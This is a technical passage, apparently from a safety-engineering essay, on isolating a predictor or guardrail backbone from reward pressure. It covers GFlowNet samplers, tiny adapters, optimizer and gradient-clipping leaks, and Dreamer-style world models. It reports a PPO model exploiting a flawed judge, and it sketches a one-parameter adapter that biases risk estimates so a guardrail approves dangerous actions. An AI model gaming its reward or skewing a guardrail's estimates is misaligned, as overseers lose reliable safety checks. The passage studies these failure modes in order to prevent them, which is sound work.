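| GFlowNet without worked solutions | 22.6 | 5.8 | 3.4 |

PPO failed partly because the judge was unreliable. For 8 + 7 + 2 + 7, the PPO model just repeated the sum without using the calculator. The judge's reward for this repetition was about 11,000 times higher than for the correct working (natural logarithms of −2.39 and −11.72). Hu and colleagues argue that a GFlowNet copes better with a faulty reward because it matches the whole distribution instead of settling on one kind of output.

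That explanation seems incomplete. By the same figures, a sampler that matched its target exactly would write the useless repetition about 11,000 times as often as the correct working. Hu and colleagues put worked solutions among the stored texts at the start of training. These probably kept the sampler close to sensible answers, and without them it did worse than PPO. So the experiment is good evidence that the complete method works on sums, but weaker evidence that GFlowNets are robust to a flawed reward. Hu and colleagues also state that their method improves how a model uses its knowledge but doesn't correct that knowledge, so it doesn't address miscalibration.

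### Rewards from probabilities and rewards from outcomes

The reward in these experiments depends only on the judge's weights and existing text, so training can score an explanation without showing it to a user or waiting to see its effects. An explanation's potential to alarm the public or please a customer doesn't change its reward unless that potential makes it more or less probable as an explanation.

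Such a reward seems compatible with consequence invariance. Bengio and colleagues also forbid a loop in which a model's deployed answers produce the gradients that train it, but training a sampler on fixed data with a frozen judge doesn't create that loop.

But the same algorithm works with any positive reward. *Amortizing intractable inference in diffusion models for vision, language, and control* (2024) extends the approach to models that generate images and other data, and samples in proportion to p(x) × r(x), where r can be any outside constraint or score. In the two-middle example, the products 0.06 and 0.02 gave the second middle a 25% chance. If r measures how much users like an explanation, and they like the second middle nine times as much as the first, the products become 0.06 and 0.18. The second middle's chance rises to 75% with no new evidence for it. So a developer can't show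 that a sampler is free of outcome-based reward just by naming the algorithm that trained it.

Even when the reward is made only of probabilities, the sampler learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, as the repeated sums show. This is a failure of accuracy, and it can happen without the sampler having any goal in the outside world. With the adapter off, the judge's own weights are unaffected, but an answer that relies on the sampler's explanations can still be worse.

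### How few parameters reward training needs

Recent experiments suggest that an adapter can learn from reward even when it is tiny compared with the model. This matters because sharing a backbone would have little point if each adapter had to be nearly as large as the model. Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion weights, on math problems with a reward for correct answers. Rank-1 adapters, the smallest ordinary kind, reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise of the experiment. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B gave similar results on a larger and harder set of problems.

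Thinking Machines Lab had expected this from an argument about information. In the policy-gradient algorithms it used, the model writes an answer, and the reward determines how strongly to reinforce or discourage it. Only that one score carries information about the reward, so an answer marked simply right or wrong provides at most about one bit. Training on about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each therefore supplies at most about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has three million weights. Supervised learning can provide about one bit per token, and low-rank adapters did fall behind full fine-tuning on large supervised datasets. The argument may not apply to algorithms that learn a world model, because they can extract more information from each attempt.

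Some evidence comes from outside mathematics. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes a study of RLHF on a seven-billion-parameter model in which adapters matched or slightly outperformed full fine-tuning while using much less memory.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, replaces BA with

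UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

Here U, Σ and V come from the original matrix W and describe the strongest directions in which it already transforms features. The matrices P are random and fixed, and only the numbers v are trainable. Many layers can share the same few numbers, so the whole adapter can have as few as one parameter.

Qwen2.5 7B scored 91% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with 13 trained parameters (26 bytes) and 95% with 120. Supervised fine-tuning with adapters of the same sizes reached only 83% and 84%. The size of the gain is uncertain because Morris and colleagues report two scores for the untrained model. The 13-parameter adapter gained 15 points over a baseline of 76%, but their comparison across several tests lists 88.2% for the untrained model and 91.8% for the adapted one, a gain of 3.6 points.

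The results on harder problems are more informative. Averaged over six tests, the untrained model scored 40.3%, the 13-parameter version 50.1% and the fully trained version 55.2%, so training 13 parameters gave about two thirds of the improvement from full training. With 196 parameters, the average was 53.2%. Smaller models benefited less from adapters this small.

The choice of Qwen probably matters. Morris and colleagues found that Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five parameters. They mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pre-training. Thinking Machines Lab used Llama in its main experiments because Qwen's pre-training data is known to improve its performance in mathematics. All the TinyLoRA results come from mathematical tasks.

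A steering vector is an even simpler adapter: a list of numbers added to the features at some layer, the same for every input. Reward can train it while every original weight stays frozen. In the toy network, the feature becomes wx + s. The policy loss has a gradient of −b = −0.5 on s, so one step raises s from 0 to 0.1 and the prediction to 2.1, the same as with the low-rank adapter. The two differ on other inputs. If x is 3, the steering vector still adds 0.1 to the feature, while the adapter adds 0.3. In a deep network, later layers can turn the constant shift into different effects on different inputs. A vector for a layer with 4,096 features has 4,096 trainable numbers, many more than the smallest TinyLoRA adapters have, but it can only shift features, not recombine them. Removing the vector restores the original model under the same conditions as switching off a low-rank adapter.

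Reward training may also change relatively little when every weight is free to move. Morris and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Sagnik Mukherjee and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, for the finding that its updates are small and relatively sparse. A sparse update leaves many weights unchanged, which is different from having a low rank. With B = (1, 2) as a column and A = (3, 4) as a row, the rank-1 product is

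| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Row 2 | 6 | 8 |

and changes all four weights of a two-by-two matrix. Adding 1 to just the top-left and bottom-right weights is sparser but has rank 2. A sparse update to the original weights gives the developer no switch, and the backbone fails the reward-swap test if even one weight depends on the reward.

### Small updates and large effects

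Twenty-six bytes (208 bits) are far too few to store the methods of school algebra, so the abilities that appear after such training must come mostly from what the frozen weights could already compute. Morris and colleagues suggest, as one theory of their results, that the model already has the knowledge and only has to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. Thinking Machines Lab did see its models' reasoning grow longer during training, with more checking and backtracking. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) also reports that studies have found that reinforcement learning changes a base model's internal features less than supervised fine-tuning does.

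This makes it more plausible, but doesn't prove, that a reward-trained head could work with features it can't change. An adapter acts inside the network, where a small change in an early layer can alter everything later layers compute, whereas a head receives only the final features. The base model may contain all the information needed for a good answer without ever combining it in a form a head can use.

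A small update could still be harmful, because it can change a model's behavior substantially. The 13-parameter adapter raised Qwen's score on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, from 3.3% to 16.0%. The information argument limits how many different adapters 26 bytes can describe, but not how much each one can change the model's behavior.

Suppose an adapter has a single parameter, which lowers the log-odds of every risk estimate by 3. (The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of harm to the probability of no harm.) An action with a 10% risk then appears to have a risk of about 0.55%, and a guardrail that blocks anything above 1% would approve it. Bengio and colleagues' chatbot example requires 10,000 underestimates, and this one parameter could produce all of them. Their safety argument relies on training that doesn't favour such a pattern, but training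 an adapter on user approval or completed tasks might favour it.

Similar test scores don't rule out other differences. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that LoRA and full fine-tuning leave weight matrices with very different structures. Low-rank updates may still offer some protection, since Morris and colleagues cite earlier work in which such updates helped models retain existing knowledge. But that evidence concerns average forgetting, and a predictor could retain most of its knowledge while becoming biased on the few questions that affect its reward.

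An adapter does make such a bias easier to look for, because a developer can ask the model the same questions with the adapter on and off and compare the probabilities. Questions about the actions that earn reward deserve the most attention, because an average over general knowledge could hide a large shift in a few answers.

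## Separate optimizers and the links they leave

Some training programs give the predictor and the reward-trained head separate optimizers instead of freezing weights or using a stop-gradient between them. This prevents the policy head's optimizer from changing the backbone, as intended, but the backbone's own optimizer may still apply the policy gradient to it.

### Which gradients an optimizer applies

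In each training step, the backward pass computes the gradient of a loss for every trainable weight the loss depends on and stores it with that weight. The optimizer then uses the stored gradients to update the weights on its list. According to PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics*, the backward pass accumulates gradients, so a second loss adds its gradient to whatever is already there, with no record of which loss each part came from.

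In the three-weight network, suppose the predictor's optimizer lists w and a, and the policy's optimizer lists b. If the program runs the backward pass for both losses before either optimizer takes a step, the stored gradient on w is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. The predictor's optimizer applies this gradient and moves w to 2.1, as it did with no boundary.

Clearing the stored gradients helps only at the right moment. PyTorch's *torch.optim.Optimizer.zero_grad* specifies that an optimizer resets the gradients of only the weights on its own list. Because w isn't on the policy optimizer's list, that optimizer can't remove the gradient of −0.5 that the policy loss left on w.

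| Order of operations in each round | w after round 1 | w after round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both backward passes, both steps, clear everything | 2.1 | 2.26 |
| Prediction loss, step, clear w and a; then policy loss, step, clear b | 2 | 2.1 |
| Clear w and a, prediction loss, step; then clear b, policy loss, step | 2 | 2 |

The mistake in the second order is easy to miss because the first round looks right and the policy gradient reaches w one round late. The third order works because it clears w's gradient just before the prediction loss's backward pass. The program can also compute each loss's gradient only for the weights on the matching list, so the −0.5 never appears on w. PyTorch also has a command that clears the gradients of the whole model. According to PyTorch, this is equivalent to the optimizer's command only if that optimizer lists every weight.

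If each weight gets its gradient from only one loss, a single Adam optimizer makes the same updates as two with the same settings, because Adam keeps separate running averages for each weight. Hassler and colleagues list just one optimizer for FoAViS, the Adam-based AdamW, and the stop-gradient keeps the gradients separate.

Published agents are often designed so that several losses train the shared layers. In *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) describe an agent whose policy, value heads and world model share an encoder. Some of the value heads estimate future harm, such as hitting obstacles, and a shield uses these estimates to steer the agent away from actions that would exceed a safety budget. The program trains on the sum of the losses with Adam. Stop-gradients prevent two minor losses from training the encoder,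 but the value losses and part of the policy loss still train it.

This is a small version of an agent sharing a backbone with the guardrail that vets it. In a grid world with hidden hazards, the shielded agent had an average cost of 0.92 per episode, compared with 1.66 for the method it builds on, and it earned more reward, so sharing evidently didn't make the shield useless. But Kwon and colleagues didn't test a version that stops reward gradients from reaching the encoder, so those gradients may have made the cost estimates better or worse.

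### Clipping by a global norm

Even with correct lists and well-timed clearing, the two parts can affect each other through gradient clipping. PyTorch's *torch.nn.utils.clip_grad_norm_* computes a single norm, normally the square root of the sum of squares, over all the gradients it receives, as if they formed one long vector. In PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.utils.clip_grad*, the function then multiplies every gradient by

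limit / (total norm + 0.000001)

or by 1 if the result would be larger than 1. TensorFlow's *clip by global norm* gives nearly the same formula, and Optax, an optimizer library for the JAX framework, has an equivalent function.

Suppose the predictor's gradient has a norm of 1, the policy head's has a norm of 10, and the limit on their combined norm is 1. The combined norm is √(1² + 10²) ≈ 10.05, so the program multiplies both gradients by about 0.0995. This shrinks the predictor's gradient to about a tenth of its size, although it was within the limit on its own. A stop-gradient doesn't prevent this, because the policy gradient raises the combined norm even if it never enters the backbone.

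If an overflow in the policy head makes the total gradient norm infinite, TensorFlow's global-norm clipping replaces every gradient with NaN. PyTorch's clipping formula, with its default settings, multiplies the predictor's gradients by zero, so the predictor loses that update.

Adam offsets clipping only when clipping shrinks every gradient by the same factor. Adam divides a running average of a weight's gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares, so the numerator and denominator shrink equally and the step stays the same.

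Occasional clipping doesn't cancel in this way. Suppose a weight's gradient has been 1 for a long time, and clipping reduces a single one to 0.1. With common settings, the newest gradient makes up 10% of the first average, which falls to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91. The denominator barely changes, because the newest square makes up only 0.1% of its average. The step is therefore about 9% smaller, and later steps shrink by less and less. Together they lose about 0.9 of a normal step, so the clipped batch contributes only a tenth as much as usual.

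This can change what the predictor learns if the clipped batches have something in common. Suppose it rains on half of all days, each batch covers one day, and the policy gradient is large only on rainy days because only they bring reward. Clipping then scales the rainy batches by 0.1 and leaves the dry ones alone. If p is the predicted chance of rain, a rainy batch pulls the log-odds up by 1 − p and a dry one pulls them down by p. The pulls balance when

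0.1 × (1 − p) = p

which gives p = 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9% instead of 50%. Adam doesn't correct the error, because its denominator changes too slowly to treat rainy and dry days differently.

In Hassler and colleagues' models without a stop-gradient, the policy gradient on the backbone and memory was more than ten times the prediction gradient in 2–18% of batches, and less than a tenth of it in 30–50%. The standard model has a stop-gradient, but its settings list a single clipping limit of 20. If that limit covers the whole network, a large policy-head gradient can still shrink the backbone's update. Hassler and colleagues examined clipping only in models without the stop-gradient, so the size of this effect is unknown. Clipping the predictor's gradients and the policy head's gradients in two separate calls would prevent it.

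### Loss weights and schedules

Other links mainly affect how fast the predictor learns. A predictor that learns at half speed should still approach the right probabilities if training lasts long enough. Its weights may end up different, though, so such a link can make the backbone fail the reward-swap test without favouring any particular answer.

A fixed loss weight doesn't depend on the reward, so it isn't a link in itself, but it can strengthen the clipping link. Multiplying the policy loss by 10 hardly changes how a separate policy head learns under Adam, because Adam divides the factor out. But it makes the policy gradient ten times larger in the global norm, so clipping may shrink the predictor's gradient more. Kwon and colleagues multiply the value loss by 10 and the world-model loss by 1, with a clipping limit of 1. If that limit covers the whole network, the value loss may often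 determine how much clipping shrinks the world-model gradient.

A small loss weight is also a poor substitute for a stop-gradient. Hassler and colleagues trained a model without one on ADE20K and cut the policy loss weight from 0.1 to 0.01. AdamW rescales gradients, so the policy head's steps stayed about the same size. But the backbone receives both gradients, and there the policy gradient became ten times weaker relative to the prediction gradient. The model kept up with the stop-gradient version for about eight passes through the data and then fell behind, scoring 11.5 against 17.4 after 32 passes. This was a single run, but it suggests that weakening the gradient only delayed the damage.

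Some programs adjust loss weights automatically. In the variant that kept the policy less certain, Hassler and colleagues set a target of 3.5 for the policy's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty. After each step, the program multiplied the weight of the entropy loss by exp(0.01 × (3.5 − entropy)), so an entropy of 2.5 raised the weight by about 1%. A similar rule that balanced the policy loss against the prediction loss would let reward affect how fast the predictor learns.

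A shared learning-rate schedule can also let reward affect the predictor. FoAViS raises its step size over the first 2,000 steps, holds it constant and then halves it at fixed intervals, so its schedule doesn't depend on reward. If a program halved the step size for the whole network whenever reward stopped rising, a policy that got stuck early would slow the predictor's learning, and the predictor might still be inaccurate when training ended. Giving the predictor its own schedule, based on time or prediction loss, removes this link.

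### Normalisation statistics and replay

A batch normalisation layer rescales features to keep them in a convenient range. During training, it uses the current batch's mean and spread, and keeps running averages of them to use later. It updates these averages in the forward pass, so neither a stop-gradient nor leaving the layer out of the optimizer's parameter list prevents them from changing.

Suppose the running mean of a feature is 2 on the predictor's data, and each new batch contributes 10% of the updated mean. The policy head then trains on a batch of high-reward situations in which the feature averages 4. Running that batch through the backbone raises the mean to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.2. When the predictor later receives a feature of 2, the layer subtracts 2.2 and passes on −0.2 instead of 0. The prediction can change even though no weight has changed.

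The same thing can happen to a frozen backbone. An example in PyTorch's documentation freezes every weight of ResNet-18, an image network, and gives the optimizer only a new final layer. ResNet-18 uses batch normalisation, so its running averages would still change if the engineer trained the new layer with the network in training mode, the default. Switching the backbone to evaluation mode during the policy head's forward pass stops the updates. FoAViS uses instance normalisation, which can rescale each input using only that input's statistics, without running averages.

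Value heads sometimes have their own running statistics. Kwon and colleagues use PopArt, which subtracts a running mean from each value target and divides by a running standard deviation. With a mean of 10, a target of 12 becomes 0.5 if the standard deviation is 4, and 1 if it is 2. The program updates these statistics outside the gradient, but they still affect the shared encoder because they scale the value loss that trains it.

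Prioritised replay affects the training data directly. Many agents store past experience in a replay buffer and train on samples from it. Prioritised replay samples an experience more often if the value head's prediction for it was badly wrong. This speeds up the value head's learning, but a predictor trained on the same samples learns distorted estimates of how often things happen.

In the earlier example, 30 of 100 recorded jumps across lava succeeded. If a successful jump earns 1 and a failed one 0, a well-trained value head predicts 0.3, so its error is 0.7 for each success and 0.3 for each failure. Sampling in proportion to error gives the successes a total weight of 30 × 0.7 = 21 and the failures 70 × 0.3 = 21. A world model trained on these samples learns a success rate of 50% instead of 30%, and more training won't correct it. This problem is separate from a policy choosing which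 data to gather, because the recordings haven't changed.

The predictor can avoid the distortion by drawing its own uniform samples, as Dreamer 4 does for video prediction, or the program can divide each sample's loss by its priority. With that division, the successes count for 21 / 0.7 = 30 and the failures for 21 / 0.3 = 70, which restores the true rate.

### Checking the boundary

A developer can begin by comparing the optimizers' parameter lists. Every backbone weight should be on the predictor's list and no other. The comparison has to use the stored weights rather than their names, since two layers with different names can share the same weights. The developer should also check which gradients each clipping call receives.

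The next step is the same gradient check as for a stop-gradient, which tests that no reward-trained loss sends a gradient to the backbone. The program has to clear all stored gradients before it tests each loss. PyTorch can clear a gradient by setting it to "None" instead of zero, and the gradient is then guaranteed to stay "None" if the weight receives no gradient in the next backward pass.

A gradient of `None` is better evidence that a path is blocked than a gradient of zero, which can be a coincidence. In Hassler and colleagues' ImageNet model without a stop-gradient, 70% of the sampled policy gradients into the memory were exactly zero at one stage of training, because the policy was nearly certain where to look. A test on a few such samples would have missed the open path.

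The difference also affects the update, because PyTorch's optimizers skip a weight whose gradient is `None` but still take a step if the gradient is zero. AdamW shrinks each weight at every step, so with a step size of 0.2 and a decay of 0.01, w would fall from 2 to 1.996 on a zero gradient. Adam's running averages can also keep moving a weight after its gradient has dropped to zero.

To catch changes that don't come from gradients, the developer can hash the backbone before and after a complete update of the reward-trained head. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any stored number does, so the two should match. It has to cover batch normalisation's running averages as well as the weights, or it will miss changes to those averages. The comparison won't detect the effects of clipping or prioritised replay, because they act during the predictor's own update, when its weights are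 supposed to change.

Detecting those links requires the reward-swap test, which repeats training with a different reward function and the same seed. Saving a hash of the backbone after every step helps locate the link by showing when the two runs first differ. If the backbones differ after the first update, a gradient or the clipping is a likely cause. If they first differ when the step size changes, that suggests the schedule is the cause.

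A test that only reverses the reward can miss these links. In the toy network, reversing the reward reverses the policy gradient but leaves its norm unchanged, so clipping shrinks the predictor's gradient by the same factor in both runs. In the lava example, giving successful jumps −1 instead of 1 leaves the size of every error unchanged, so the world model again learns 50%. The developer should therefore include a run in which every reward is zero. With no value errors, the program would sample the jumps evenly, and the world model would learn 30% instead of 50%.

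If the policy head and the predictor share a random number generator, the reward can also affect the predictor through it. A policy that finishes its episodes sooner may draw fewer numbers, which changes the order of the predictor's next batches. Repeating a run with the same reward won't reveal this, because the policy draws the same numbers again. Using separate generators removes the problem.

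## Predicting reward as part of modelling the world

In many agents, a reward-prediction loss trains the backbone but the policy gradient does not, as in the second phase of Dreamer 4. Their designers treat reward as another part of the environment to predict, like the next image. Although predicting reward affects a backbone differently from maximising reward, training on this loss still counts as reward pressure, because a different reward function would produce different weights and the backbone would fail the reward-swap test.

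### Accurate rewards and high rewards

A policy loss is low when reward is high, whereas a reward-prediction loss is low when the predicted reward matches the recorded one. In the three-weight network, suppose the second head is now trained to predict reward instead of maximizing it. Its output is bz = 1, and its loss is ½(bz − r)², where r is the recorded reward.

| Loss on the second head | Gradient on w | w after one step |
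|---|---|---|
| Policy loss, −bz | −0.5 | 2.1 |
| Reward prediction, r = 1.6 | −0.3 | 2.06 |
| Reward prediction, r = 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Reward prediction, r = 0.4 | +0.3 | 1.94 |

Training on the policy loss raises w however high the reward already is, whereas the reward-prediction loss can raise or lower w and has zero gradient once the prediction is right. With r = 1.6, the first step on the reward-prediction loss raises the other head's prediction to 2.06, when the true value is 2. But more training can remove this error, because some settings of the weights, such as w = 2, a = 1 and b = 0.8, make both prediction losses zero. The policy loss has no minimum, because it keeps falling as bz grows.

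A value head's targets depend on both the reward function and the policy, so a value loss also makes the backbone's training depend on the policy's current behaviour.

### How reward can decide what a backbone remembers

Even a perfectly honest reward-prediction loss can change what the backbone encodes. Suppose a backbone receives two independent inputs, each with an average of 0. The first has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 1. The backbone can output only one number, a weighted sum of the two inputs, from which a prediction head has to reconstruct both. A reward head reads the same number, and the reward happens to equal the second input. The total loss is

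error on first input + error on second input + λ × error on reward

where each error is the average squared error and λ is the weight of the reward-prediction loss.

If the backbone drops an input, the best guess for it is its average, so the error equals its variance. Keeping only the first input gives a loss of 0 + 1 + λ × 1 = 1 + λ. Keeping only the second gives a loss of 4 + 0 + 0 = 4. The backbone therefore keeps the first input when λ is below 3 and the second when λ is above 3.

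Mixing the inputs doesn't help. If a share t of the output's variance comes from the first input, the loss is

4(1 − t) + (1 + λ)t

This is linear in t, so its minimum is at one end, except at λ = 3, where it equals 4 for every mixture.

When λ is above 3, reward determines what the backbone retains, but no belief becomes optimistic. If the first input is normally distributed, the prediction head can still correctly assign about 68% probability to values between −2 and 2, but this prediction is vague even though an exact one was possible. A calibration test wouldn't detect this loss of information, because the probabilities are correct.

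Reversing the sign of the reward wouldn't reveal the effect either. The backbone would still keep the second input, because predicting the negative of a number requires the same information as predicting the number. To reveal the effect, the tester has to make the reward depend on something else. If the reward equalled the first input, keeping that input would give a loss of 1 and dropping it would give a loss of 4 + 4λ, so the backbone would keep it at any λ.

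The conflict arises because the backbone can store only one number. With two, it could keep both inputs and bring every error to zero for any λ. A real backbone has thousands of features, but the world contains far more detail than they can hold, so some competition is likely to remain.

### Dreamer and its two gradients

The Dreamer agents that preceded Dreamer 4 provide direct evidence on how much reward prediction matters to a shared backbone. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) describes the first version, in which a world model encodes each image into features and learns to reconstruct the image, predict the reward and predict the next features. The agent then trains its policy and value heads on imagined futures.

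The world model stays fixed during this practice. The gradient of the value estimate passes back through the imagined events to the policy head, much as a gradient passed through the frozen weight w to reach v. If the same update also trained the world model, it could raise the imagined reward by making the predicted dynamics more favourable than the real ones.

Hafner and colleagues compared three ways of training Dreamer 1's world model on simulated control tasks. Reconstructing images worked best on most of them. Training with a contrastive loss, which teaches the features to match their own image rather than others in the batch, solved about half of the tasks. Predicting reward alone was not enough. It could in principle be enough with a large and varied dataset, but each step supplies only one reward, compared with 12,288 numbers in a 64 × 64 × 3 image. The first two methods also included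 reward prediction, so the comparison doesn't show what happens without it.

The second version, *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), filled that gap by using a stop-gradient to block each loss in turn from training the features and comparing the agents on 55 Atari games. The policy and value gradients didn't reach the features in any version.

| Gradient blocked | Games with worse scores | Better | Tied |
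|---|---|---|---|
| Image reconstruction | 51 | not listed here | not listed here |
| Reward prediction | 22 | 15 | 18 |

Without the image gradient, scores dropped in all but four games. Blocking the reward-prediction gradient had no clear effect overall. The split was 22 to 15, and chance alone would produce one at least that uneven about one time in three.

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, repeated the experiment with Dreamer 3 on 14 varied tasks. This time the value loss also trained the features, so they blocked the reward and value gradients together. Performance again depended mostly on reconstruction, and they suggested that later versions could learn from recordings without rewards, as Dreamer 4 did in its first phase. Dreamer 3 also starts its reward head's output weights at zero to prevent large false predictions early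 in training. This also means the reward head sends no gradient to the backbone on the first step, just as b = 0 would block it in the toy network.

These results suggest that insulating the backbone need not reduce an agent's performance much, but the blocked reward-prediction gradient may already have been weak. *HarmonyDream* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2023) points out that Dreamer 2 gives the image and reward losses about equal weights, even though the image loss sums errors over every pixel. In the paper's measurements, the reward loss was about a hundred times smaller than the image loss.

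They raised the weight of the reward-prediction loss from 1 to 10 and 100 on three simulated robot tasks, and the agent learned from much less experience. To find out why, they trained world models on a fixed set of recordings of a robot pulling a lever. With a weight of 1, the model predicted that the lever would move with the robot's arm even when the robot had failed to lift it, and it predicted the wrong rewards. With a weight of 100, it predicted both correctly, so here the reward-prediction loss corrected an error about the world itself. The features also revealed the simulator's true state better, although this is weak evidence about details irrelevant to the task.

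Removing the image loss altogether made the agent worse and its results more erratic, so Ma and colleagues designed a method that balances the two. It replaces each loss L with

L/σ + ln σ

and learns σ during training. The best σ equals the average loss, so each loss gets a weight of 1/L. An image loss of 1,000 and a reward loss of 10 would get weights of 0.001 and 0.1, which makes λ equal to 100. Because a tiny reward loss would get an enormous weight, the final version uses ln(1 + σ) instead. At a loss of 0.01, this lowers the weight from 100 to about 9.5. The reward function then affects the backbone in a second way, since how hard the reward is to predict determines how much it counts.

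The method raised performance on robot tasks by 10 to 69 percentage points. But in *DyMoDreamer* (2025), a similar scheme only matched fixed weights on the Atari game Pong and did worse on the other three games tested. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) still uses a version of the method to train one agent on many tasks.

Designers may also change the training data to improve reward prediction. *TransDreamer* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes an option to draw a fixed share of the agent's training examples only from attempts that earned a reward. A world model trained on that mixture would overestimate how often attempts succeed, as in the lava example.

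### Models that only need to get the reward right

Some agents don't reconstruct observations. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, learned to play board games and Atari games with a model trained to predict rewards, values and good moves. It can plan with features that don't contain enough information to reconstruct the board. Dreamer does reconstruct observations, which, as *MuDreamer* (2024) explains, forces all the information in them to pass through the model's internal state.

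Such models are based on value equivalence, which Grimm and colleagues set out in 2020. As Ma and colleagues summarise it, the model's predicted rewards along a course of action should match the real ones, but nothing else about the environment has to match. For example, if a robot can deliver a parcel through either of two corridors, and both take the same time and earn the same reward, the model can represent them as one. Its reward predictions are just as accurate if it omits that a child is asleep in the second corridor.

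A model can also get the average reward right and the probabilities wrong. Suppose an action leads to an outcome worth 10 or an outcome worth 0, with equal chances. A model that always predicts a single outcome worth 5 gives the correct expected value, so an agent that maximises the average would choose the same actions as it would with an accurate model. But the model assigns a 0% chance to an outcome worth at least 8, when the true chance is 50%. The predictor in the λ example lost a fact but could still be calibrated, whereas a purely value-equivalent model has no loss that trains it to be calibrated.

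This makes value equivalence a poor basis for a general predictor, but it can be sensible for an agent. Ma and colleagues note that such models tend to do better when the environment is too complicated to model fully, because they don't use capacity on irrelevant detail. But reward is a sparse signal, and Hafner and colleagues observe that MuZero requires a lot of experience.

### Learning the world before the task

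The opposite approach is to train the world model before anyone specifies the task. Plan2Explore (Sekar et al., 2020) has an agent explore without any task reward. It trains several small models to predict what will happen next and directs the agent to places where their predictions differ. If three models predict 1, 2 and 3, the variance is about 0.67, so the place is worth visiting. If they all predict 2, the variance is 0 and there is probably little to learn. The agent later receives a reward function and uses the existing world model to learn the task.

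Exploration does use a reward of its own, for disagreement, but this doesn't depend on which task comes later. Chen and colleagues cite this work for the view that a world model can be general knowledge, reusable across many tasks. The designs differ in which losses train the shared features:

| Design | Observations | Rewards | Values | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer 1 (2019) and Dreamer 2 (2020) | yes | yes | no | no |
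| Dreamer 3 (2023) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| MuZero (2019) | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Plan2Explore (2020), before the task | yes | no | no | no |

In the λ example, training without reward means setting λ to 0. The backbone then keeps only the first input, so a reward head added later can't recover the second and predicts no better than always guessing the average. Dreamer 2's results suggest that real tasks rarely lose this much information about reward, since a backbone that reconstructs images usually keeps most of what the reward depends on.

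### What a reward head reads

In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (July 2026), Smolyanskiy and Shock tried to measure this overlap between reward and observations in a small world model. They trained a Dreamer-style model on 872 episodes of people playing LunarLander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land gently. The model's state consists of 256 numbers that act as a memory and 16 that it corrects after each new observation. A planner uses the model to simulate 25 steps ahead and choose actions with high predicted reward.

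The reward observability fraction is based on the direction in which a small change to the state would alter the predicted reward most. This direction has one part that would also affect the current or upcoming observations, over 25 steps, and another that would not. The fraction is the squared length of the observable part divided by that of the whole direction. A companion measure does the same for the part that actions can influence.

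Smolyanskiy and Shock proved that, in a simplified linear version of the model, those observations carry information about every observable direction and none about the rest. The real model behaved similarly. Disturbing its state in the supposedly unobservable directions changed the predicted observations only 1% to 2% as much as disturbing it in observable ones.

The fraction has a serious weakness, because it depends on the units of the features. Suppose the predicted reward is the sum of two features and only the first affects observations. The fraction is then 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. If we double the first feature and halve the head's weight on it, the model predicts the same reward, but the fraction falls to 0.25 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.2.

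Rescaling the state by how much it varies in the data removes this problem. In the LunarLander models, this correction raised the fraction from between 0.20 and 0.37 to between 0.85 and 0.93, so most of what the reward head used in practice was information that observations could reveal. This fits the Dreamer results, although all these models were trained with the reward-prediction loss, so they can't show what the features would contain without it.

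The study also restricted the reward head to the 16 corrected numbers. It ran this experiment with one random seed on two types of graphics processor. The returns below are averages over the last ten saved models. A return above 200 counts as a perfect landing.

| Processor | Reward head reads | Raw fraction | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | whole state | 0.221 | 157.6 |
| RTX 5090 | 16 corrected numbers | 0.280 | 124.1 |
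| RTX 3080 | whole state | 0.196 | −31.9 |
| RTX 3080 | 16 corrected numbers | 0.284 | 15.1 |

The restriction raised the fraction on both processors. Smolyanskiy and Shock checked only the RTX 3080 pair with the corrected measure, which rose from 0.836 to 0.881. The effect on performance is unclear, because changing the processor made far more difference than changing the head. A reward-swap test on such a system would therefore have to keep the hardware fixed.

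This experiment limits the reward head's input but doesn't block the head's gradient, so the reward-prediction loss still trains the 16 numbers and the layers that produce them. A test of reward pressure would need to put a stop-gradient on the head's input and then compare what the features contain.

After more runs, Smolyanskiy and Shock withdrew the claim in earlier versions of their paper that the fraction could predict when planning would fail. The correlation between the raw fraction and the planner's return ranged from −0.71 to +0.79, and none of the 108 statistics they screened reliably predicted failure. Five of eight LunarLander runs in one set collapsed, while none did on Reacher, a simpler robot-arm task. Nearly all the evidence comes from LunarLander, whose eight-number observations already describe the craft's full physical state. A task with cameras or hidden objects would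 test the measure better.

A result more directly relevant to safety concerns crashes, which have a reward of −100. The model predicted about −80 once it had observed a crash, but only −7 to −10 when it simulated the same crash 25 steps ahead. The planner therefore relied mainly on the small, frequent rewards for a steady descent. A model trained to predict reward can evidently still underestimate the rare penalty that matters most.

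### Which facts a predictor should keep

Letting reward shape the features makes sense for an agent with a single task. If the task is to move a lever, the agent needs to know whether the lever moved, and remembering the pattern on the table would waste capacity. Schneider and colleagues found that encoders trained from scratch group situations by reward, which is consistent with this, as are the gains from giving reward prediction more weight.

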